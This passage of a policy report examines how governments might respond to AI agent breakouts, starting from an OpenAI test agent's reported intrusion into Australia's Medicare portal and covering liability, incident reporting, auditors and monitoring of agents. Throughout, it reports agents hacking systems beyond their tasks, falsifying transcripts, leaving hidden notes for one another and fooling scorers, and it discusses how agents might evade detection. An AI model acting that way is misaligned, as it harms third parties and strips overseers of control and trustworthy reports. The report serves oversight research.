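Australian law already prohibits breaking into computers, and a government taskforce set out to determine whether anyone had broken that law, but the government has not published an answer. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges for that reason, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody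 had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not establish that no crime took place.

The most likely obstacle to a prosecution is the mental element of the offence. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to cause access to restricted data and know that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI's staff had set a harmless research task and did not know about the intrusion until weeks later. The Code can attribute intention to a company if its managers permitted an offence or its culture encouraged it. Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution, but a prosecutor would have to prove permission or encouragement of this kind, and OpenAI says it never wanted the access.

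Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, seemed to have this gap in mind when he said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

The review recommends considering a standalone "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The trial would be about the company's precautions, and prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at the company intended the intrusion or knew about it.

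The model for such offences is bribery law. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024. How far an AI version would shift the burden of proof to developers depends on its drafting. If the failure to take reasonable steps is part of the offence, the prosecution has to prove that failure, using records mostly held by the developer. If reasonable steps are a defence, as in bribery law, the developer has to produce the records and persuade the court that it took those steps.

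Around 26 May, more than three weeks before the Medicare portal intrusion, a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission. A court could ask what the company changed after that, and why it let a model with reduced safeguards access live government websites.

But the offence also requires harm, and Albanese has described the direct consequences as minor. If unauthorised access to unpublished statistics does not count as harm, the offence would not have covered the incident that prompted it. The phrase "reasonable steps" is also vague, because the field has few settled standards. A court would probably look to published safety standards, so the offence may depend on the government writing good ones first.

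### What the government has promised

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Several are only recommendations that officials consider a measure, so accepting them does not commit the government to adopting those measures.

The criminal offence is in this category. The Attorney-General's Department, the Department of Home Affairs and the federal police are to consider options, so headlines announcing criminal penalties were premature.

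The government has gone further on reporting than the recommendation. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, describes a recommendation to consider making companies report incidents within set times. But Albanese presented mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents" as settled policy, in remarks quoted in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. Ministers have also promised a safety regulator with the power to penalise companies that breach mandatory safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly". The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

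None of this was law in early December 2026, and Information Age expects legislation in 2027. The opposition Coalition has welcomed the safeguards, which improves the chances of a bill. The government has not said how quickly companies would have to report, but it expects to give those that report on time a safe harbour from some penalties.

If the law requires companies to report misaligned behaviour, it would cover more than the American state laws do, including intrusions like the one into the Medicare portal. Australia doesn't need a report on every agent that misbehaves overseas, so a sensible limit would be to require one only when an agent reaches, or tries to break into, a system in Australia.

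Independent evaluation of models will be harder to arrange. The agent that entered the portal ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so tests of products on the Australian market would have missed it. Staffing is another problem. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?", referring to the skilled people who would test models and investigate incidents.

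The review also recommends clarifying how government agencies handle and pass on vulnerability reports, according to HeadTopics. This is probably the easiest improvement on the list, because it does not need a new criminal offence or OpenAI's cooperation. A staffed contact point for AI developers could have saved most of the nine days between the email and word reaching the Prime Minister's office.

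The government has withheld the full review, apparently on national security grounds, so the public cannot judge how well the recommendations fit the findings. Marles said the review confirms that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the government learned of the break-in from the developer of the AI agent responsible.

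### Other countries without a frontier developer

Many governments are in Australia's position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no company that has trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They include the EU, since France's Mistral AI falls below that threshold by the paper's estimate. The paper is a working draft and describes the rules as of 30 July 2026.

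The paper covers provisions in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all of the bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on what they find. Australia's institute also lacked that power under the 2025 plan.

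Most existing duties to report incidents come from older laws and apply to the organisations those laws already regulated, such as banks or online platforms. They are poorly suited to an incident like the Medicare one. Services Australia could report the intrusion only after learning of it, and OpenAI, which knew a month earlier, was not the organisation affected.

Schwab and colleagues also find no mechanism in their sample for combining related incidents that are too small to report individually. OpenAI's agents passed messages on a German wiki, interacted with a software library, searched Australian health statistics and gathered fire records in New South Wales. Each event looked minor to the authority concerned, but together they show agents repeatedly getting around the limits of their tasks, over several months and in several countries. A national regulator in Australia would see only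 the Australian incidents unless other governments shared their reports or developers had to disclose related incidents abroad.

In the paper's view, countries like these cannot individually write treaties that bind frontier developers, but they could help build the practical arrangements to support such treaties. For incidents, these could be fairly simple: a common reporting form, a list of contacts who answer at night, and an agreement to forward any report that concerns another member's systems.

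### What would make a foreign developer comply

Anton Leicht, whose sceptical argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks countries without a frontier developer have little power over those who build the models and should concentrate on governing how AI is used. The Medicare incident is a difficult case for that advice because OpenAI was running the agent in its own tests. Nobody in Australia was using it, so rules for Australian businesses or users would not have applied.

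Australia has some leverage over OpenAI because the company sells its products there and would not want to lose the market. Australian lawmakers could avoid the EU's dispute over unreleased models by placing the duty on any frontier developer that does business in the country, whichever of its models causes the incident.

Compliance would also depend on cost. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies can follow strict AI rules in one market and ignore them in others, because they can keep the same expensive model and change only the paperwork. A reporting duty is mostly paperwork, and OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, though badly, before the planned penalty existed. A deadline would require it to write sooner. Safer testing would demand more because, apart from crude measures such as blocking Australian government addresses, OpenAI would have to change how it runs its agents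 everywhere. Australia alone may be too small a market to make it do that. Adopting requirements close to the EU's would make compliance cheaper and refusal more costly, since developers would face the same demand in both places.

The government also has reasons to hold back. It wants AI companies to build data centres in Australia, and HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* suggests that the threat of prison for executives could deter them. The US government has already criticised Australia's rules for large technology companies. The data centres could eventually make enforcement easier, though, because a company with expensive buildings in Australia would find it harder to ignore Australian courts.

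## Outside auditors and evaluators of AI companies

Australia's promised regulator would penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models. How the auditors who do these checks are hired and paid affects how honest they can be.

Several American laws and company commitments of 2026 deal with outside checks on frontier developers. Illinois' SB 315, whose reporting rules are described above, also requires yearly audits. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 cover who may audit AI. Six companies promised an external auditor in an accord they signed at the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records.

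| | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813, AB 1405) | White House accord | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | Any company that wants an audit | The developer | The developer, by agreement |
| What the auditor may see | Everything reasonably necessary | Whatever the client allows | Not specified | Models and records, on terms the developer agrees |
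| Standard | The act's rules and the developer's own safety framework | State law, or methods the auditor proposes | Whether the company's controls work "as intended" | No common standard |
| Who gets the result | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | The client | A committee of the company's board | Depends on the agreement |
| After a bad result | The Attorney General can sue | No automatic penalty | The board committee sees that the company fixes it | Depends on the agreement |

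### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The final text from the Illinois General Assembly bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the findings.

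The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, and any other material the audit reasonably requires. To protect secrets, the developer may insist that auditors read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor then judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the act on safety frameworks. That part requires a developer to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. The audit therefore mainly shows whether the developer follows its plan, and a developer whose plan requires little may pass easily. Developers can also change their plans during the year if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

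Even so, such an audit could cover a subject that OpenAI excluded from the investigation by METR and Redwood. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the plan must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. If OpenAI's plan had covered the tests of July 2026, an auditor could have asked whether staff followed it when they let the tests resume. But the answer might have come many months later, because the audit is annual.

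Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer makes the redactions itself but has to describe and justify them. A bad report brings no automatic penalty, but the Attorney General could use it to sue the developer for breaking its own framework, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Failing to arrange an audit carries the same maximum penalties.

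Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules require equivalent audits. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify, because it is voluntary and contains almost none of the detail in the Illinois act.

### California's rules for auditors

California has set rules for AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these auditors charge market rates to the companies they assess if the fee does not depend on the result. It gives them no right of access, so a company can decide what to show them.

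Lawmakers had considered a stronger version. An early draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards.

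The final law drops both ideas. An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies will help to identify standards. Dropping the presumption removed developers' main reason to buy an assessment, but it was probably still the right choice, because the presumption would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier.

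AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell audits that check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work or negotiating for a job with a client during the audit. An audit firm also may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months on the matter under review. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit, but lawmakers removed that rule, so an auditor can take a job with a client soon after giving it a favourable report.

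The audit report goes to the client and must list anything the auditor could not examine. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register. Registration mostly requires auditors to supply information, such as the standards they use. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

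California's frontier law, SB 53, does not require outside audits, so at least at first the register will do little to check frontier developers unless they volunteer to be audited. Both new laws could matter more if California later copied Illinois's audit requirement, because the state would already have a list of auditors and a way to discipline them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

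Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, partly to make sure they do not hack into systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator will check it again, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Under the White House AI accord, external auditors assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the audited firms will be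 setting the standards for their own audits. The accord does not promise the auditor's report to the public or the government.

The board committee is the most useful part. Directors who receive an auditor's written warning cannot easily claim later that they did not know of the problem, and shareholders could hold the warning against them. But directors answer to the company, whose interests may differ from those of an outsider whose server an agent attacks.

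Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord adds no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The government's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027, within 120 days of its creation on 4 October (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). At the end of November, Fischer and Presta counted the signing of the accord among developers' steps towards governing themselves, but mentioned no audit carried out under it.

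### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

Continuing access could solve a problem that METR and Redwood had in August, when they learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some transcripts. An evaluator already at OpenAI in May might have heard about the notes that agents were leaving for one another, and would have had no product or deadline to protect when deciding whether to raise the alarm. An embedded evaluator can also watch models that a company never releases, and several of the 2026 breakouts began with such models.

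Working closely with a company can also make an outsider reluctant to criticise it. Banking supervisors have stationed examiners inside banks for decades. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks. His 2009 report described examiners who had become too deferential to the banks where they worked, and colleagues who were afraid to speak up. An evaluator who is at Anthropic or OpenAI by invitation is in a weaker position than those examiners, who were public employees with legal powers.

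Under a pledge, the company and the evaluator decide the important terms. Readers of a future report from an embedded evaluator will need to know whether the company could edit it, whether the evaluator could go to the authorities without permission, and who could end the arrangement. Until the companies publicly commit to answers, the pledges are hard to compare with a legal duty.

### The Gujarat experiment

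In all four arrangements, the company under examination has a large say in who examines it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised trial of how much this matters, run over two years with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Gujarat already required many polluting factories to undergo a yearly environmental audit. The auditor measured the factory's air and water pollution and reported the readings, which the regulator could use against the factory. Each factory chose and paid its own private auditor, so a strict auditor risked losing the client.

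The trial covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- *Assignment.* The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- *Pay.* Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- *Rechecking.* Engineers from independent technical colleges went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
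- *Rewards for accuracy.* In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported figures just below the limit. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit.

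The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the usual spread in emissions between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they get their work. It is less clear which change helped most, because the researchers introduced several together.

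### How far the AI arrangements follow it

None of the four arrangements assigns auditors at random, pays them from a central pool or routinely repeats their work. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but that rule would not have solved Gujarat's problem. A developer can still pay a fixed fee and hire a different auditor the next year if the report is critical, and the auditor knows this before writing it.

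California comes closest to rechecking auditors' work, since the agency can investigate a registered auditor. But under AB 1405, an investigation starts when somebody reports a violation, and the client who receives the audit report has little reason to complain that it is too favorable. Gujarat's engineers caught false readings by returning to factories that nobody had complained about.

Illinois could adopt more of the Gujarat design with a fairly small change to its law. Large developers already must pay the state a share of the cost of administering the act. The state could collect audit fees the same way and randomly assign an auditor to each company. However, random assignment would need several qualified auditors without conflicts of interest, and there may not be enough by 2028.

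In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a system closer to inspected auditing. He would require a qualified third party to test models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model whose risks it judged unacceptable. Inspecting the testers would add a check that the accord he later signed lacks, though it would still matter who chose the tester for each model. The proposal calls for the same caution as Anthropic's draft bill, because the company has an interest in the rules.

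The analogy with factories is weak in several respects. One is that an AI agent, unlike a factory chimney, may recognise that it is being tested, as Cohen and colleagues warn. If the agent then distorts the result, a second honest tester would get the same misleading result, and paying evaluators better would not fix the problem.

AI also lacks a standard as clear as Gujarat's legal limit on dust, which engineers could compare with their measurements. Two competent evaluators may disagree about how much risk an agent poses. Even the best incentives for auditors achieve little if nobody acts on their findings. Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to close, while the Illinois Attorney General can seek a fine that would be small for a large developer.

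Much of an AI audit, though, concerns facts that do not change between checks, such as whether a developer ran a promised test before releasing a model. The developer's logs also show whether staff received an alert and how long they took to respond. A second auditor could recheck a random sample of such claims and release a harmless imitation of a rogue agent to see whether the company's monitors detected it. The lesson from Gujarat applies best to these parts of an audit, which are also most of what the Illinois law covers.

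### Government evaluators

Governments can avoid the problem of payment by testing models themselves. Britain and the United States each have an institute for this. The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and started with up to $10 million, which Congress allowed it for 2024.

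Both institutes depend on developers for access to models, though not for funding. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test major new models before and after their release. The British institute has also tested models before release by agreement with their developers. It has no legal power to demand a model, so a company unhappy with a published result could be slower to share its next one. An auditor who wants to keep a client faces a similar but stronger pressure.

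An executive order of 2 June 2026 widened the American arrangement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* describes a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector". The order encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The order is mainly about cybersecurity, and early access gives banks or power companies time to fix weaknesses that a new model could exploit. Thirty days is a short time to find out how an agent behaves over long tasks, especially if the developer is still changing the model.

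The framework for these reviews was still confidential three months later. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked the president to publish it and to develop it openly. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the exact tests would help developers train models to pass them. But the government could still disclose what kinds of risk it tests for and what happens when a model fails. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the government's evaluators assessed Anthropic's Fable 5 well in June.

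Government and private evaluators face the same dangers as developers. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents it was testing had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during a test at a private outside laboratory. An evaluator therefore needs isolation and monitoring at least as good as the developer's, even though it usually has less money and knows less about the model.

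Illinois law requires the developer to report a critical safety incident, even when somebody else is running the model. This leaves a gap, because if an outside laboratory notices a breakout and does not tell the developer, the developer may never learn of it. Contracts between developers and evaluators could require immediate notice, but a legal duty on evaluators would also cover those without such a contract.

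### Secrets, skills and false reassurance

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. An auditor who sees several companies' methods could carry ideas from one to another, and the theft of model weights or transcripts could do more serious harm. Illinois tries to prevent leaks with on-site reading and limits on copying, and California's agency must consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend a verification organisation. These precautions slow auditors down. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have struggled to compare more than a thousand transcripts if they had been unable to copy any records. A secure computer on the developer's premises, with software that the auditor has checked, would let auditors analyse the data without taking it away.

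A shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. The best candidates often come from the developers, and each rule against conflicts of interest shrinks the pool. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards as meeting many of its requirements. Accountants are good at checking whether a company followed its procedures, but most could not judge whether a test of an agent was sound. Supporters of audits reply that only a handful of companies need a frontier audit, so a few dozen specialists would meet much of the need. Illinois allows for mixed teams by requiring auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

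Money also affects independence, as with the $400,000 of free computing that METR and Redwood accepted from OpenAI. Auditors who accepted free computing would owe the developer a favour, but if they bought it themselves they would have to pass the cost on to the client. The American institute's $10 million for 2024 would have paid for 25 analyses of that size, with nothing left for salaries. A levy on developers could pay for computing as well as fees, which would let auditors run a model made by a different company.

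False reassurance may be the most serious danger. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, welcomed the White House accord because it "should give people more confidence" in each laboratory's technology. If the public hears that an independent auditor has approved a company, few people will ask whether the auditor tested the agents or only compared the company's records with its plan. In this respect, the old audits in Gujarat were worse than no audits, because the auditors told the regulator that most of the dirty factories were clean.

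The new laws offer some protection against this. Illinois requires the auditor to describe its methods and what it reviewed, and AB 1405 requires a list of what the auditor could not check. California must also state that it endorses neither the auditors on its register nor the systems they assess. These statements will help regulators and journalists who read the whole report, but a company can still advertise that it passed the audit.

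Requiring auditors to publish their failures as well as their approvals would help more. If a company's agents escaped controls that an auditor had approved, the auditor would have to explain publicly what it had missed. Clients and regulators could then compare auditors' records, which they cannot do while most reports stay with the companies that paid for them.

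## Proposals to monitor agents once they are in use

An auditor may examine a developer only once a year, and an incident can be reported only if someone notices it. Some researchers therefore want to monitor agents continuously. An outside body could search for public traces of misbehaving agents, or developers and websites could build identification and record-keeping into agents' ordinary traffic.

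### An international body that looks for public traces

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international body to detect loss of control, in which AI acts outside human direction. The body would rely mainly on open-source intelligence, which journalists and human rights investigators use to piece together events from public information. Governments, AI safety institutes, universities, civil society groups and individual analysts could contribute. Software would sort through the material and flag items for people to judge.

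The proposal addresses two situations. In one, an agent escapes its developer, copies itself to outside servers and acquires computing power and money. In the other, an organisation gives an agent legitimate access to something important, such as military supplies, and the agent gradually pursues its targets in ways nobody intended while staff come to depend on it. Bollinger and colleagues would concentrate on the second situation for now, because today's agents already have the abilities it requires. They cite a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was asked in December 2025 to fix a routine bug. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

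They list twelve kinds of trace and rate each by how easily an outsider could detect it and how much it would reveal. The table shows seven.

| Trace | Ease of detection | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users in which an AI deceives or defies them | High | High | Hard to verify |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High | Nobody has tested it on real cases |
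| Traffic to the companies that run frontier models | Medium | High | Ordinary software sends the same traffic |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an agent is doing | Medium | High | Analysts may believe them too |
| Unexpected connections or copies on outside servers | Low, but high with legal access to data | High | Most of the data is private |
| Unexplained shifts in an organisation's purchasing or budgets | High | Medium | Many other things cause them |
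| Activity without breaks or at inhuman speed | Medium | Low | Agents can imitate human hours |

Only the first of these methods has had a large trial. Another organisation, the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collected more than 183,000 conversations with AI that users had shared publicly. It identified 698 credible incidents of scheming-like behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, or about four per thousand conversations, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold over that period. But people tend to post conversations because they are strange, so the rate is a poor guide to AI use in general. Part of the increase may come from more people using agents and posting about them.

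Bollinger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 14 specialists over twelve weeks. They did not test any of the methods themselves, and they describe their framework as exploratory.

Their most original suggestion is to watch traffic to model providers. An agent can run on an ordinary laptop, but a frontier model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, and few companies operate such models. An escaped agent that relied on a frontier model would have to send each step of its reasoning to one of those companies. One interviewee called watching this traffic the most reliable detection strategy available today. But much legitimate software contacts the same addresses, so only unusual volume or timing would stand out.

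### Telling a rogue agent from a person

A monitor that sees suspicious activity has to work out whether an agent is acting on its own, a person is directing it, or nothing is wrong. Bollinger and colleagues considered three kinds of evidence: the timing of actions, the decisions behind them and the output.

The interviewees had little confidence in timing as a way to tell agents from people. One AI agent had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do, but a capable agent could limit its activity to working hours. Individual decisions are not much better evidence, because an agent and a person may respond alike to the same security barrier. The two may differ more over a whole attack, because human criminals often buy stolen passwords or tools from one another, while an agent might do everything itself.

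The interviewees thought an attacker's output was the most reliable sign of whether it was a human or an agent. A human tends to do the minimum, such as disguising one function in a program, while an agent might disguise the whole program. They would also suspect an agent if a very sophisticated attack had a trivial target.

Other interviewees doubted the whole approach. A security engineer said that years of trying to flag abnormal computer behaviour automatically had never really succeeded, and that lists of known attack patterns compiled by people had worked better. A software engineer thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, and would apply the same security checks to both. That is sensible advice for a company defending its servers, which has to stop the intruder either way, but it is less useful to a body meant to detect loss of control, because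 warnings about criminal groups and runaway agents should go to different people.

The evidence is also noisy. Companies may exaggerate stories about their AI to impress customers and investors, and many accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, apparently belonged to people or followed human instructions. Corporate security teams do not usually record whether an attack involved AI, so nobody knows how common the supposed warning signs are in ordinary attacks.

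When *Signals in the Noise* came out on 23 June 2026, its authors knew of no confirmed case of a rogue agent on which to test the framework. Incidents disclosed since then allow a rough check, with mixed results. Outside researchers found posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki, so public traces did reveal some agent activity. The attack on Hugging Face also fits the idea of disproportionate effort, because agents broke into a company to learn how to fool an automated scorer. But OpenAI was running the agents itself, so their requests to the model presumably stayed within its own systems, and anyone watching traffic to model providers would have seen nothing unusual. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal left its traces in the portal's records and OpenAI's, which the public could not see.

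### What stays in private hands

How much an outsider can see of an agent's activity depends on where the agent runs. When a company runs an agent in its own cloud account, the useful records belong to that company and the model's provider, and outsiders see almost nothing without a leak. A software vendor may run one agent for hundreds of client companies, each of which sees only its own activity. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's computer leaves almost no trace elsewhere.

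Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most informative evidence is in cloud companies' logs, bills and records of calls to models. They are less consistent about traffic to model providers. They say in their summary that outsiders can monitor it without privileged access, but seeing it at scale requires access to somebody's network. They also suggest investigating whether the law requiring British internet providers to keep records for a year would allow anonymised analysis of this traffic. That would use state power over private data, which is quite different from open-source research.

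### "Monitoring, not regulation"

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that the institutional response "must be monitoring, not regulation". They argue that existing rules deal with foreseeable harms and improve through experience, whereas a loss of control might be irreversible by the time regulators had learned from it. A monitoring body could start now, with charitable money and no new law. It would leave the response to an incident to others, because monitoring and responding are different jobs.

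The slogan is a reasonable description of what this one body should do, since a body that cannot punish anyone may find it easier to get information, as NASA does from pilots. But it conflicts with the rest of the paper if it is applied to the whole response. Bollinger and colleagues also ask governments for mandatory incident reporting and for legal access to private data about infrastructure. They describe regulation as the only realistic way to widen that access in the long run, because cloud and model providers have little reason to share data voluntarily. Yet in their advice to policymakers, they judge that mandatory disclosure is unlikely to succeed politically and recommend voluntary sharing, as financial firms do when they pool warnings about fraud.

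The proposed body therefore needs regulation to see the most serious cases. It also needs someone to act on its warnings. If a monitor had traced the ongoing attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, OpenAI would still have had to halt the test, voluntarily or on a government's order.

### Rules on money and security

The body would need about $50 million for its first two to three years. Bollinger and colleagues want most of this to come from charitable foundations and none from AI companies, even through an intermediary foundation. They would limit the share from any single donor or region, because most donors in this field are American or British and have their own views about which AI risks matter. Governments could contribute through international organisations. Developers could lend computing power or staff, or give access to models, under written agreements that gave them no influence over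 what the body studied or published.

These terms are stricter than those under which METR and Redwood Research used OpenAI's models for free in the Hugging Face inquiry. A ban on company money still leaves the problem of borrowed computing. Bollinger and colleagues themselves warn that a monitor cannot judge a developer independently if it depends on that developer's computers.

The body's files would attract spies, and its published methods could teach agents or their operators how to avoid detection. The plan is to publish the general framework, share detailed detection signatures only with a restricted group, and test the methods against attempts to evade them. Restricting the signatures would make it harder for volunteers to contribute and for outsiders to check whether an alarm was justified, which weakens the case for an open network.

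### Identifiers, live checks and logs

A monitor would have an easier job if agents identified themselves and somebody kept records of what they did. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, analyse three ways of arranging this:

- *Agent identifiers* tell others that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. A request to a website could carry the identifier in its header, the part of a web request that describes the sender.
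- *Real-time monitoring* uses software to check an agent's actions as they happen and flag or block some of them. It does not require anyone to store the actions afterwards.
- *Activity logs* record what went into and came out of the agent, so that investigators can reconstruct events later.

An identifier can point to an "agent card", a file that might list the agent's user and developer, the tools it can use, its test results and any previous incidents. Shamir (2024) explains in *AI Agents* that if one agent creates others, their identifiers could also show which agent created which. Chan and colleagues present these measures as options that need more research, and do not ask governments to require them immediately.

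*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifying each "instance" of an AI system, meaning one particular running copy, because existing logins are not enough. The token that lets an agent use a hotel-booking service usually identifies only a user or device, and only to that service, so nobody can use it to connect the booking with what the same agent did on another site. An ordinary user account also doesn't distinguish between several agents working for one person.

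Identifying individual instances matters when many copies of a model run at once. An investigator who knew only that the Hugging Face attackers ran on two OpenAI models could not tell which of about 700 agents did what. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats instance-level identifiers as a foundational control, along with logs of every action and every message between agents.

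*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), from GovAI, proposes shared systems outside the agent that would link actions to agents and people, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. It compares these systems to HTTPS, which protects web traffic whichever browser or website people use. The tools for detecting and repairing harm are less mature, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

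### Who sees an agent open an account

Suppose a user asks an agent to open an account with an online shop. The agent runs on a developer's model in a rented data centre. It loads the registration page, fills in a name and email address, submits the form and clicks the link in the confirmation email. Four parties could each see part of this.

| | Without identifiers | With identifiers and logs |
|---|---|---|
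| The shop | An internet address, a browser label, the form and its timing, all of which may look human | That an agent sent the form, which company runs it, and a reference to quote in a complaint |
| The developer | The user's request and the agent's actions, unless it has promised not to keep them | The same records, filed under a reference that staff can search for |
| The cloud provider | Computing use, bills and the addresses contacted, but usually not the encrypted contents | Little more, unless a law or contract makes it link heavy use to particular agents |
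| A public body | Nothing, unless it receives a complaint or uses legal powers | Still nothing automatically, but a complaint now shows which company to ask |

If the agent later used the account for fraud, the shop could give the agent's reference to a regulator. The regulator would find the agent card and ask the developer to investigate the agent or shut it down. If a start-up had built the agent on another company's model, each company would hold part of the records, and the regulator might need both parts.

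An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic took 72 days to detect it. If the message had carried an identifier, the police could have asked the company about it as soon as they became suspicious. But a developer has to remember to attach identifiers during tests, and must do so at a point that the agent cannot alter, such as the gateway through which its traffic leaves. An agent that bypasses the gateway, as OpenAI's agents might have done, also bypasses the identifier.

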